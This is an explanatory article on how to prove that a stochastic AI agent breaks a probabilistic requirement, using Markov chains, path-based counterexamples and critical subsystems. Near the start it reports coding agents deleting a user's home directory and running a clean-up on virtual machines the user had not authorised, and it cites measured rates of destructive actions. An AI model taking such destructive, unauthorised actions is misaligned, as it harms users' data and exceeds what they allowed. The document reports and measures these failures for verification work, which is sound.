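# What counts as evidence that a stochastic AI system violates a requirement

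## Requirements that allow some failures

A stochastic AI system draws its outputs at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. At each step, a language model normally assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Rules for such systems often allow a small rate of failure because nobody can guarantee that a random system will never fail, but allowing some failures makes it harder to say when a system has broken its rule. Probabilistic model checking, a branch of computer science, can determine this precisely when the system's probabilities are known, by calculating how likely the system is to reach a bad state. For language models and the agents built on them, people mostly have to rely on samples of behaviour.

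The operator of a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, allows it to delete files outside its working folder in at most 1% of runs. In one run, the agent makes such a deletion and wipes a folder of photographs. That run would prove a violation if the rule were "never", but it doesn't prove that the agent violates the 1% limit. An agent that fails in 1% of runs on average complies with the rule, and it still has a 63% chance of at least one such deletion over 100 independent runs.

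The rule is invented, but agents do fail like this. In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), described a handful of reports in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often the agent was running with full access and no sandbox (a barrier that confines a program to part of the machine). To set up a temporary folder, it tried to redefine the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory by mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes a similar case inside the company, in which a user authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines and the agent, unable to find them by name, ran its clean-up on three others. A 1% limit is also plausible. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of third-party notes by hugobowne on Anthropic's results,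 reports that on one test of destructive actions Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2% and Mythos Preview 0.8%.

A *run* is one complete execution of the system, here from the programmer's request to the agent's last action, and its record is a *transcript*. A *failing run* does what the requirement forbids. The *judge* decides which runs fail. It may be a person, a fixed rule (such as a script that compares the disk before and after) or another model. The *violation rate*, p, is the true probability that a run fails, for stated inputs and sampling settings. The *threshold*, θ, is the largest violation rate the requirement allows. In the example, θ is 0.01, so the agent violates the requirement if p is greater than 0.01.

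Judging whether a run violated the requirement can be hard. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user describes losing a folder outside the project after giving the agent full access and asking it to clean up "generated/source-control junk". Whether the agent disobeyed or interpreted a loose instruction broadly depends on how the requirement defines an unwanted deletion. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines an agent's safety property as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, and concludes that writing such specifications is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. A judge can also get a run wrong, which matters a good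 deal when failures are rare ("Errors in judging runs and dependence between them").

### The system as a Markov chain

To say exactly what p is, it helps to have a model of the system. A Markov chain consists of states and the probabilities of moving between them, where the next step depends only on the present state. Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*, an introductory survey, add a starting state and labels that mark some states as targets, which in safety work are usually the bad ones. A very crude chain for the coding agent needs three states:

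| From | to Working | to Finished | to Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.900 | 0.098 | 0.002 |
| Finished | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Deleted | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent starts in Working. At each step it keeps working with probability 0.9, finishes cleanly with probability 0.098, or deletes something outside its folder with probability 0.002. Once it reaches Finished or Deleted, it stays there. A path is a sequence of states, and its probability is the product of its step probabilities. For example, the path Working, Working, Deleted has probability 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0018.

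The probability p is the sum of the probabilities that the agent fails at the first step, the second, the third and so on, which is 0.002 + 0.0018 + 0.00162 + … = 0.02. It is quicker to let x be the probability of ever reaching Deleted from Working and solve x = 0.9x + 0.098 × 0 + 0.002 × 1, which also gives 0.02. Ábrahám and colleagues compute failure probabilities in larger chains the same way, with one equation for each state.

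The requirement can be written P≤θ(failure), meaning that the probability of eventually reaching a failure state is at most θ. Ábrahám and colleagues write P≤λ(♦target), and *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses P∼p(Fφ). Both ♦ and F mean "eventually". For the three-state agent, P≤0.01(failure) is false, because the agent has a 0.2% chance of a deletion at each step and takes ten steps on average, which gives a 2% chance per run.

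A language model with fixed weights, a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings forms a chain of this kind. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, define the state as the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far, and a step as the addition of one token, with the probability the model gives to that token. A word can depend on something said pages earlier, but those pages are part of the state, so the present state is enough to predict the next step. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) gives a lemma that, for a context window limited to K tokens, the windows form a Markov chain even though the single tokens need not.

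For an agent, the state must include files as well as text, because the result of a command depends on what is on the disk. It must also include anything else the agent's commands can read or change.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different texts just ten tokens long, so nobody can write out the chain and solve its equations, even though it is well defined. A tester who samples one output sees one path, and as Kapoor and colleagues point out, a safe output establishes only that this path is safe.

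The other is that p belongs to the whole configuration, so changing the prompt gives a new chain with a new p. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the company's tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulated office work, with and without a written policy on when to stop and ask for the user's approval. Sol took destructive actions at a rate of 2.9% without the policy and 0.0% with it. The weights were the same both times, so "the violation rate of GPT-5.6 Sol" is not a definite quantity until the rest of the configuration is specified.

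### Four readings of "at most 1%"

The phrase "at most 1% of runs" leaves open which runs. Write p(x) for the violation rate on input x, and w(x) for the share of all requests that input x makes up. Then the operator of the coding agent might mean any of these:

| Reading | In symbols | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No run ever fails | p(x) = 0 for every x | One failing run, correctly judged |
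| At most θ on a given input | p(x) ≤ θ for one named x | Failing paths from that input with total probability above θ, or too many failures when someone repeats that input |
| At most θ on average over a stated distribution of inputs | Σ w(x)p(x) ≤ θ | Too many failures among runs on inputs drawn from that distribution |
| At most θ on every input | p(x) ≤ θ for all x | One input with its own rate above θ, however the tester found it |

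(How many failures are "too many" is a matter for a statistical test, the subject of "Testing a requirement with runs sampled on demand".)

An agent can satisfy one reading of the requirement and violate another. Suppose 90% of requests are bug fixes, with a violation rate of 0.1%; 9% are software upgrades, with a rate of 1%; and the remaining 1% are requests to free up disk space, where the agent deletes something it shouldn't 20% of the time. The average is 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.2% = 0.38%, which is within the 1% limit, but the rate on disk-space requests means the agent fails "at most 1% on every input". The average can also change even if the agent doesn't. If disk-space requests grow to 5% of the total and bug fixes shrink to 86%, the average rises to about 1.2%, which is over the limit.

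The claim that a system never fails in a given way is easy to refute, and a model that samples freely is nearly incapable of meeting that standard. The usual way of turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a nonzero probability, so every text is possible unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. A guarantee that the failure never happens therefore has to come from outside the model. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, notes that none of the reported GPT-5.6 deletions happened with either the sandbox or the approval settings of OpenAI's coding tool in place.

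Model checking has a standard way to handle requirements that cover every input. A model may leave some choices open, such as which request the user types, and a *scheduler* is a rule that settles them all. Ábrahám and colleagues count the property as true only if the bound on failure probability holds under every scheduler. For a finite model, it is enough to check the scheduler that makes failure most likely. Nobody can compute that worst case for a language model, so Kapoor and colleagues instead take the largest failure probability over the prompts an attacker has found within a given number of queries. That number can only go up as the search continues, so a high value would show that the system violates such a requirement, but a low value might just mean that the attacker stopped early.

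The published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate how much the inputs matter. The 2.9% came from tasks that OpenAI had deliberately made treacherous, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks taken from the company's internal use, a monitor raised 73 flags (0.135%) for serious misbehaviour, which included other misconduct as well as deletions. Vaughan attributes a still lower figure to OpenAI's June preview card, 0.019% for destructive behaviour in internal simulation, against 0.003% for the previous model, GPT-5.5. The three measurements count somewhat different things, so the inputs can't explain the whole gap. Still, the model would exceed a 1% limit on destructive actions on the treacherous tasks and stay well below it on the ordinary ones. Whether a system meets a limit of "at most 1%" on average is therefore undefined unless the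 requirement specifies the distribution of inputs.

### Per run, per command, per hour

A rate also needs a unit. One failure in 10,000 runs sounds negligible, but over 10,000 independent runs the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. (It is the same 63% as for 100 runs at 1%, because in both cases the expected number of failures is exactly one.)

Now suppose the 1 in 10,000 is per command, and a typical run contains 200 commands. The chance of a failure during a run is then about 2%, which breaks a limit of 1% per run. With 100 commands, the chance would be just under 1%, and the agent would meet the limit. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecasts the rates of some failures per conversation turn, such as about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. To work out how many conversations would contain a failure, a reader needs to know how long conversations are and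 whether the failures cluster.

Aviation engineers ran into the same difficulty with flights and flight hours. MathPages, a website, compares two aircraft systems that both just meet a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours on an aeroplane that makes ten-hour flights. One system's hazard grows with the length of the flight, while the other's is the same for every flight. On an aeroplane that makes two-hour flights, the first system still meets the limit, but the second exceeds it, failing five times as often per hour because there are five times as many flights in the same number of hours. Coding agents could have hazards of both kinds. The risk of a mistake in setting up a temporary folder may arise once per run, whereas a careless delete command can come at any point and becomes more likely as runs get longer.

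### Where thresholds come from

Someone has to choose θ, and in aviation the reasoning is on record. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from accident history. If 10% of accidents stem from the aircraft's systems, those systems caused about four accidents per 10 million flight hours. Because safety ought to improve, the objective for all systems together became less than one per 10 million hours. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so dividing the allowance equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. The Federal Aviation Administration's certification guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, also has a section on calculating the average probability per flight hour.

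The history in that argument is empirical, but the wish to do better and the round number of 100 are decisions. The operator of the coding agent could reason similarly. If a company makes 10,000 runs a year and would accept one stray deletion a year, it needs a threshold of 1 in 10,000, since a threshold of 1% would permit 100 deletions a year.

China's standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025, also sets numerical limits on failures. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a service must give acceptable output on at least 90% of 1,000 test questions and refuse at least 95% of 300 questions that it should refuse. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it becomes binding in practice when the regulator refers to it in enforcement. CSET (2025), the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, finds it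 unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid turnover of models in the Chinese industry.

These are pass marks on a test, which is not quite the same as a limit on p. If the questions are drawn at random, a service whose true failure rate on such questions is 10% will pass the 1,000-question test a little more than half the time, and so will one that is very slightly worse.

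### The fact and the evidence

Whether p exceeds θ is a fact about the system, its settings and its inputs, whether or not anyone has tested it. Evidence is what someone can produce to show that fact, and test results can easily make a compliant system look worse than one in violation. If the limit is 1%, a coding agent with a violation rate of 2% has a 36% chance of getting through 50 test runs without a failure, while an agent with a rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of at least one failure in the same test.

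If a Markov chain is known, its failure probability can be calculated without finding any failing paths. The equation for the three-state agent gives 2%, so P≤0.01(failure) is false. Ábrahám and colleagues describe finding a *counterexample*, a set of failing paths whose total probability exceeds the threshold, as a separate job for dedicated algorithms, which start only after the model checker has refuted the property. When people know an agent only from its runs, the failing runs come first. Anyone who claims that p is above 1% has to infer this from those runs, because nobody has observed the rate directly.

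## Sets of paths that prove a violation in a known model

The most likely way for the three-state coding agent to break its rule is to delete something at its first step, which happens in 0.2% of runs. The next most likely is to work for one more step and then delete something, which happens in 0.18% of runs. The operator allows violations in up to 1% of runs, so no single path proves that the agent exceeds the limit. But the seven most likely failing paths together have a probability of about 1.04%, and anyone who accepts the probabilities in the chain can check that sum by hand and conclude that the agent fails in more than 1% of its runs.

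Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, worked out which sets of paths count as such a proof and how to find the best one. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) credits a 2007 paper by Han and Katoen with the first attempt to define counterexamples for probabilistic systems. Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum (2008), in *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking*, note that researchers took up the problem only fifteen years after the first studies of probabilistic model checking. When the requirement is that something never happens, a model checker searches for a bad state and the path it took there is the counterexample, but solving the equations for p does not produce such a path.

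### Evidences and counterexamples

Han and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a chain of six states. A run starts in s₀, and these are the steps that matter:

| From | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| s₀ | s₁ (0.6), s₂ (0.3), u (0.1) |
| s₁ | s₂ (2/3), t₁ (1/3) |
| s₂ | t₁ (0.5), t₂ (0.3), s₂ again (0.2) |
| t₁ | t₂ (0.7), s₂ (0.3) |

The requirement is that the probability of a run reaching t₁ or t₂ without first passing through u is at most 0.5. If t₁ and t₂ were deletions and u were the user's approval of them, this would be a limit on unapproved deletions. In this chain, 10% of runs go straight to u and the rest reach t₁ or t₂ without first passing through it, so p is 0.9 and the chain violates the requirement.

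An *evidence*, in the vocabulary of Han and colleagues, is a path that begins in the starting state and ends as soon as the forbidden event occurs. They list five:

| | Evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₀, s₁, t₁ | 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.20 |
| 2 | s₀, s₁, s₂, t₁ | 0.6 × 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| 3 | s₀, s₂, t₁ | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| 4 | s₀, s₁, s₂, t₂ | 0.6 × 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| 5 | s₀, s₂, t₂ | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

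Infinitely many others go round the loop at s₂ before they fail, and those share the remaining 0.14.

A *strongest evidence* is one that no other evidence beats in probability. Paths 1 and 2 tie for the title at 0.2, well short of 0.5. The five paths together, with 0.76, exceed θ and so form a *counterexample*. A *minimal* counterexample has as few paths as any counterexample can have. Here that number is three, because even the two strongest evidences reach only 0.4. Two sets of three are enough: paths 1, 2 and 4, with 0.52, and paths 1, 2 and 3, with 0.55. The *smallest* counterexample is the minimal one with the highest total, which makes it paths 1, 2 and 3. (Han and colleagues print 0.56 for this set, a slip in the addition that doesn't affect the result.)

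A minimal counterexample has the fewest paths possible, which is a stricter condition than every path being necessary. Paths 1, 3, 4 and 5 total 0.56, and dropping any one of them brings the total below 0.5, but the set isn't minimal because a different choice needs only three paths. A minimal counterexample also doesn't have to include the likeliest failure. If the threshold were 0.1, path 3 would be a minimal counterexample on its own, although path 1 would be clearer evidence. For that reason, Han and colleagues prefer the smallest counterexample, which is the minimal one that exceeds the threshold by the largest margin.

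### Why no path may extend another

An evidence has to stop at the first failure because the sum would otherwise count the same runs twice. The path s₀, s₁, t₁, t₂ has probability 0.14, but every run that follows it has already failed at t₁ and is included in the 0.20 for path 1. A run can follow two different paths only if one is the beginning of the other. If no path in the set extends another, each covers a separate group of runs, and their probabilities can be added.

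Without this rule, a tester could appear to refute almost any limit. The three-state agent stays in Deleted forever once it gets there, so the path Working, Deleted has probability 0.002, and so does every longer path that adds more steps in Deleted. The probabilities of six of these paths sum to 0.012, which looks like a violation of the 1% limit, although all six describe the same 0.2% of runs. Ábrahám and colleagues prevent this error slightly differently. They let a counterexample contain both a path and its extension, but the extension adds no additional probability. In one of their examples, a path with probability 0.6 and its extension have a joint probability of 0.6.

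### Finding the smallest counterexample

The method of Han and colleagues turns the search into a problem of finding routes through a graph. They first simplify the chain. A run that has entered u can no longer violate the requirement, so they make u a dead end. They then add a new state, t, and replace all the steps out of t₁ with a single step to t that has probability 1, and do the same for t₂. All failing paths now end at t, and the extra step doesn't change their probabilities. This change also satisfies the rule about extensions, because a run that reaches t₁ can only go to t.

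Next they replace each step's probability q with the weight −log q, so that multiplying probabilities along a path becomes adding weights. With natural logarithms, the step from s₀ to s₁ weighs 0.511 and the step from s₁ to t₁ weighs 1.099, so path 1 weighs about 1.609, or −log 0.2. Path 3 weighs 1.204 + 0.693 = 1.897, or −log 0.15. Less probable paths weigh more, so the most probable failing path is the shortest route from s₀ to t.

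Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest paths by working outwards from the start, always settling the nearest state it hasn't yet settled. In the example it reaches s₁ at distance 0.511 and then s₂ at 0.916, since the path through s₁ is shorter than the direct step of 1.204. It then reaches t₁ at 1.609, and the step from t₁ to t adds no distance. The algorithm requires that no distance is negative, which holds here because no probability is greater than 1. Han, in a doctoral thesis on the same subject, gives another reason to use logarithms: repeated multiplication can build up larger rounding errors than addition when paths are long or probabilities are very small.

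The shortest route gives a strongest evidence, which is seldom enough, so the algorithm goes on to the second shortest, the third and so on. It can't know in advance how many it will need. Han and colleagues therefore choose algorithms that can stop after any number of routes and resume later. One of them, by Jiménez and Marzal, keeps a short list of candidates for each state, with at most one candidate for each state that leads to it. The target t has two such predecessors:

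1. The best route to t through t₁ is path 1 (0.20), and the best through t₂ is path 4 (0.12). The algorithm takes path 1.
2. It replaces path 1 on the list with the next best route through t₁, which is path 2 (0.20), and takes that. The total is 0.40.
3. The next best route through t₁ is path 3 (0.15). It still beats path 4, so the algorithm takes it. The total is 0.55, which is above 0.5, and the search ends.

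This search always produces a smallest counterexample. Suppose it stops after k paths. The first k − 1 were the most probable, and their total didn't exceed θ. No other set of k − 1 paths can have a higher total, so every counterexample needs at least k paths. The k most probable paths also have the highest total of any set of k paths. Han and colleagues start instead from a smallest counterexample and use an exchange argument. If it left out one of the k most probable paths, swapping that path in for a less probable one would give a counterexample of the same size with a higher total, which contradicts the definition of a smallest counterexample.

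The running time depends on the number of states (n), transitions (m) and paths (k). Some requirements also set a limit (h) on the number of steps, as in "no deletion within the first 50 commands". In the table, O(…) means that the time grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets.

| Task | Failure at any time | Failure within h steps |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest evidence | O(m + n log n), Dijkstra | O(hm), Bellman–Ford |
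| Smallest counterexample | O(m + n log n + k), Eppstein | O(hm + hk log(m/n)), adapted from Jiménez and Marzal |

Dijkstra's algorithm doesn't work when the step limit h is small, because the most probable route may have more than h steps. The Bellman–Ford algorithm builds up routes of one step, then two, and so on, so it can stop at h. Han and colleagues found no existing algorithm for listing several routes under a step limit, so they wrote their own. They also report that Jiménez and Marzal's method tends to outperform Eppstein's in practice, despite a worse theoretical bound.

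These times depend on k, which can grow exponentially with the size of the chain ("Making the evidence small enough to read"). If a failing run counts only when its total use of money or energy stays below a set budget, even finding a strongest evidence is in general NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case.

### When a finite set is enough

A finite list of failing paths can always prove a violation of a requirement of the form "at most θ", even when a loop gives the chain infinitely many failing paths. If the requirement is false, the failing paths' probabilities sum to some p greater than θ. Adding these probabilities one by one brings the running total arbitrarily close to p, so the total exceeds θ after finitely many paths.

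For the three-state agent, the first k failing paths have a total probability of 0.02 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ). Six paths give 0.94% and seven give 1.04%, so the smallest counterexample to the 1% limit has seven paths. If the limit were 1.99%, the smallest counterexample would have 51.

Suppose the operator had instead required a violation rate of *less than* 2%. The agent's rate is exactly 2%, so it violates this requirement too. A counterexample would need a total probability of at least 0.02, but 0.02 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ) is below 0.02 for every k. Only the infinite set of all failing paths reaches 0.02. Han and colleagues give a similar case, in which a state loops with probability 1/2 and moves to the target or to a dead end with probability 1/4 each. The probability of reaching the target is exactly 1/2, and no finite set of paths is enough to refute "less than 1/2". The problem arises only when p equals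 θ exactly. If the agent's rate were even slightly above 2%, a finite set would again be enough.

Sets of paths are also unnecessary when a requirement demands a probability of 0 or 1. A single failing path, however improbable, refutes "the agent never fails". One path can also refute "the agent is certain to finish eventually" if it leads to a state from which finishing is impossible. In both cases Han and colleagues need to know only which steps are possible, not how probable they are.

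### Requirements of "at least"

Many requirements set a minimum, such as "the agent finishes cleanly in at least 99% of runs". The three-state agent finishes cleanly in only 98%, so it violates this requirement. A set of clean runs whose total probability is below 99% doesn't prove the violation, because the set might be incomplete. Andrés and colleagues point out that such a set always exists, since the empty set has probability zero.

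Restating the requirement as an upper limit on the opposite event avoids this problem. "Finishes cleanly with probability at least 0.99" becomes "fails to finish cleanly with probability at most 0.01", and the evidences are paths on which the agent fails to finish cleanly. The three-state agent can fail to finish cleanly with positive probability only by ending in Deleted, so the same seven paths are a counterexample to both requirements.

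In a larger chain, an agent might also fail to finish because it keeps looping, for example by repeatedly retrying a command and waiting. Such a run never reaches a bad state at which an evidence could end. Han and colleagues deal with this by finding the groups of states that a run can't leave once it enters. If no state in a group counts as success, a run that enters it can no longer succeed, so the path can end there. When the requirement has a limit of h steps, a path of exactly h steps that hasn't succeeded is also an evidence, even if it could still succeed later.

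### Models with open choices

So far every step has been random. In a *Markov decision process*, some states have several possible sets of probabilities for the next step, and a scheduler picks one. The limit has to hold under every scheduler, so a single scheduler is enough to prove a violation if the total probability of its failing paths exceeds θ (Debbi, 2016, *Debugging of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) Models*).

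Ábrahám and colleagues accordingly define a counterexample for such a model as a pair: a scheduler, and a set of failing paths that exceeds θ in the Markov chain that the scheduler produces. Paths from different schedulers can't be combined. In one of their examples, the run begins in a state with two options, α and β, and θ is 0.75:

| Option | Fails | Returns to the choice | Ends safely |
|---|---|---|---|
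| α | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| β | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The two most likely failing paths have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, but these can't be added to show a violation, because one path starts with α and the other with β, and no single rule does both. A valid counterexample in the survey uses a rule that selects α first, β after the first return and α after the second. Its three failing paths have probabilities 0.5, 0.16 and 0.1, a total of 0.76.

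Always choosing α gives a failure probability of 0.5/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.83, slightly higher than the 0.8 from always choosing β. Its three most likely failing paths have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.08, which add up to 0.78. Ábrahám and colleagues cite a general result that explains why such a simple rule is optimal. If a failure counts whenever it occurs, some scheduler that maximises the failure probability makes the same choice each time it is in a given state, without randomising. The scheduler half of the proof can therefore be a table with one choice per state. This no longer holds when there is a step limit, because the best choice may depend on how many steps remain. Han's thesis notes that such requirements call for schedulers with some memory.

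The usual procedure follows from that result. A model checker finds the scheduler that makes failure most likely, the scheduler's choices turn the model into an ordinary Markov chain, and the shortest-path method finds a set of paths in that chain that proves the violation. Computing the scheduler requires holding the whole model in memory. A method by Aljazzar and Leue avoids this by listing failing paths in order of probability and assembling a scheduler as it goes, which is why it stopped at a set that isn't the smallest in the 0.76 example.

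For the coding agent, the treatment of inputs depends on whether the operator applies the "at most 1%" limit to every input or to the average across inputs. If the limit applies to every input, the input is an open choice, and the proof must specify it. In the earlier example, the failing paths that begin with a disk-space request have a total probability of 0.2, which is enough to prove a violation. If the limit applies on average, the input is a random first step, and each path's probability is multiplied by that input's share of all requests. If disk-space requests have a 1% share, the same failing paths contribute only 0.002, and the proof must include other failing paths with a total probability of more than 0.008.

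### What the proof takes for granted

Han and colleagues assume that a model checker has already shown the requirement to be false, because otherwise the algorithm might never stop. If the operator of the three-state agent allowed 3% of runs to fail, the running total would approach 0.02 and never pass 0.03. The search would go on forever, and someone watching the total couldn't rule out that it was about to succeed.

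A total that does exceed θ still proves the violation, even if nobody has solved the equations first. Each path adds a positive probability to the sum, so the running total is always a lower bound on p. The proof also depends on very little of the model. To check paths 1, 2 and 3 in the six-state chain, a reader needs only the probabilities of five steps. The steps out of t₁ and u could be wrong or missing without affecting the proof.

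The probabilities used in the proof must be right, and there was good reason to trust them in the systems that Han and colleagues studied. One is Crowds, a protocol for anonymous web browsing that hides the sender of a message by passing it between randomly chosen members of a group. The model's probabilities come from the protocol's own rules for making these random choices. With two honest members, one dishonest member, two sessions and a forwarding probability of 0.8, the dishonest member identifies the sender with probability 0.274. The strongest evidence, the path in which the sender picks the dishonest member first in both sessions, has probability 1/9, or about 0.11.

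A coding agent's probability of deleting files at each step, 0.002 in this example, isn't set by design, so someone would have to estimate it. A small error in that estimate could mean that the smallest counterexample no longer proves a violation. If the true probability were 0.0019 and the probability of continuing stayed at 0.9, the seven paths would total 0.0099, just under the limit. The agent would still violate the requirement, with a rate of 1.9%, but the seven paths would no longer prove it. A longer list is safer, since the twenty most probable paths would still total about 0.017. The smallest counterexample is the easiest to read, but it may leave little room for error in the model because it contains no more paths than it needs.

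The labels have to be right too. In a Markov chain, the model's labels mark which states count as failures, so the judge decides this before the calculation starts. If a deletion that the user wanted is labeled a failure, the conclusion will be wrong even though the sum is correct.

For most AI agents, the step probabilities are the hardest part to obtain. They are easier to obtain for text generation if the tester can read the model's token probabilities. The tester can then multiply these along a failing output, as Han and colleagues multiply step probabilities along a path ("Exact lower bounds from a language model's token probabilities").

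## Making the evidence small enough to read

A counterexample with the fewest possible paths can still be far too long to read. Han and colleagues show this with a loop in which each pass ends in failure with probability 0.01 and otherwise starts again. A run is certain to fail eventually. The path that fails on the first pass has probability 0.01, the path that fails on the second has 0.0099, and the k most likely paths together have 1 − 0.99ᵏ. To exceed a limit of 0.999, even the smallest counterexample needs 688 paths. (The paper prints 689 beside a limit of 0.9999, which doesn't match. That limit would take 917 paths, and 689 is what the printed formula gives for 0.999, one more than necessary.)

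The last of the 688 paths has a probability of about 1 in 100,000 and differs from the one before it by a single extra pass through the loop. Reading the whole list shows only that the run repeats the loop until it fails, which is already clear from the loop itself.

Han and colleagues found much longer lists in a protocol for electing a leader. In each round, every process picks a number at random, and the process with the highest unique number becomes the leader. If no number is unique, they all pick again. With four processes and four numbers, there are 256 equally likely ways to pick, and 40 of them produce no leader. So 216 paths elect a leader in the first round, 40 × 216 = 8,640 in the second and 345,600 in the third, with a combined probability of 0.9962. To refute the claim that a leader emerges with probability at most 0.999, a counterexample would need about 12.4 million paths.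 The path counts in the paper's own experiments also run into the millions.

### The objection to lists of paths

Chadha and Viswanathan, in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, doubt that such a set can explain anything to a reader. They add that for some requirements no finite set exists, as with the "less than 2%" limit on the three-state coding agent. They propose giving the reader a small model instead of a list, and for the loop that model is the loop itself.

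They also show that the small model sometimes has to keep its open choices. In their example, a run starts in a state with two options. One leads to state A with probability 3/4 and to state B with probability 1/4, and the other reverses these probabilities. The requirement is that either A has a probability below 3/4 under every scheduler, or B has a probability below 3/4 under every scheduler. Refuting it means breaking both limits, and each option breaks only one. A single Markov chain would have to reach A and B with probability at least 3/4 each, which is impossible because the probabilities would add up to at least 1.5. One scheduler is enough to refute a single limit on the probability of failure, but not a combination of limits like this.

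Chadha and Viswanathan define a counterexample as a Markov decision process that violates the requirement, together with a relation showing how the original model can match each of that process's moves. Finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete, and even finding one close to the smallest size is probably infeasible in general. But finding one from which nothing can be removed takes only polynomial time. One simple method deletes states and transitions one at a time and restores any whose removal ends the violation.

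### Folding loops into regular expressions

Han and colleagues keep the paths but write them more compactly. A regular expression is a notation for patterns in sequences, in which a star means "any number of times, including none" and a bar means "or". Every failing path of the three-state coding agent fits one pattern:

Working Working∗ Deleted

The probability of a pattern follows from three rules. Probabilities of parts in sequence multiply, those of alternatives add, and a starred part with probability r contributes 1/(1 − r), the sum 1 + r + r² + … For the agent, this gives 1/(1 − 0.9) × 0.002 = 0.02. This one pattern replaces the seven paths that refuted the 1% limit. It also refutes "less than 2%" because it covers all the infinitely many failing paths.

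Ábrahám and colleagues work through a chain with a detour. From s₁, a run goes to the failure state s₂ or to s₃, with probability 1/2 each. From s₃, it returns to s₁ or ends safely, again with probability 1/2 each. The failing paths are

s₁s₂ | s₁s₃(s₁s₃)∗s₁s₂

The direct route has probability 1/2. The route with one or more detours has probability 1/2 × 4/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6, so the total is 2/3.

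To build such an expression, the algorithm takes the most probable failing path and removes the states along it one by one. After each removal, it links the states on either side with an expression for everything a run could have done between them. It stops when the total exceeds θ. The order of removal affects the length of the result, and Han and colleagues choose it by a rule of thumb because no efficient method can even approximate the shortest expression. The result can be short and still hard to read. In one of their examples, a five-state chain has a branch with probability 0.82 that reads s₁(s₂ | s₃s₃∗s₂)(s₅s₃s₃∗s₂)∗s₅s₃s₃∗s₄.

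### Grouping paths that differ only inside loops

Ranking paths by probability can also mislead. Andrés and colleagues give an example of a chain that branches at the start. A run goes left with probability 0.4, into a state where it fails with probability 0.5 at each step and otherwise stays. It goes right with probability 0.6, into a similar state where the probability of failing at each step is only 0.01. Runs on both branches are certain to fail eventually, and the requirement limits the probability of failure to 0.5.

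The six most probable paths all go left, because failures there come quickly. The smallest counterexample has 26 paths. Six go left, with a total probability of 0.394, and 20 go right, with a total of 0.109. An engineer reading it would probably start repairing the left branch. But even a perfect repair there would leave a failure probability of 0.6, which is still over the limit.

Andrés and colleagues put paths into one group, which they call a *witness*, if they differ only in what they do inside loops. This chain has two witnesses, the right branch with 0.6 and the left with 0.4, and the right branch alone proves the violation. They list five properties that witnesses should have:

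| Property | What it asks for | In this chain |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Paths in one witness give similar information | Paths on the left differ only in how often they repeat |
| Accuracy | More probable witnesses show where errors are more likely | The right branch comes first |
| Originality | Different witnesses give different information | One witness for each branch |
| Significance | A witness has a probability close to the threshold | 0.6 and 0.4, against 0.5 |
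| Finiteness | The number of witnesses is finite | Two |

In larger chains, the method looks for sets of states that can all reach one another. It replaces each set with direct steps from the states where runs enter to the states where they leave, and gives each step the probability of getting from one to the other. The new chain has no loops between states, so it has finitely many failing paths. Each of these represents one witness and has the same probability as the combined probability of the original paths it replaces.

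This hides what happens inside the loops. A coding agent that can always go back to planning after editing or testing has nearly all its working states in one such set, so nearly all its failing runs would end up in the same few witnesses. Ábrahám and colleagues describe a hierarchical version that finds a counterexample in the simplified chain, then lets the user expand any set that looks suspicious and search again in more detail.

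### A fragment of the model that already fails too often

Another remedy is to show part of the model instead of paths. A *critical subsystem* is a subset of the model's states, with their original step probabilities, in which the probability of failure already exceeds θ. Runs that leave the subset count as safe, so the subsystem's probability of failure cannot exceed the full model's.

Ábrahám and colleagues use a chain of nine states with a failure probability of 11/12 and a limit of 0.4. Four states are enough to refute the limit, with s₃ as the failure state:

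| From | Steps kept | Steps left out |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | s₁ (0.5), s₂ (0.25) | s₅ (0.25) |
| s₁ | s₂ (0.5), s₃ (0.5) | none |
| s₂ | s₁ (0.5) | s₄ (0.5) |

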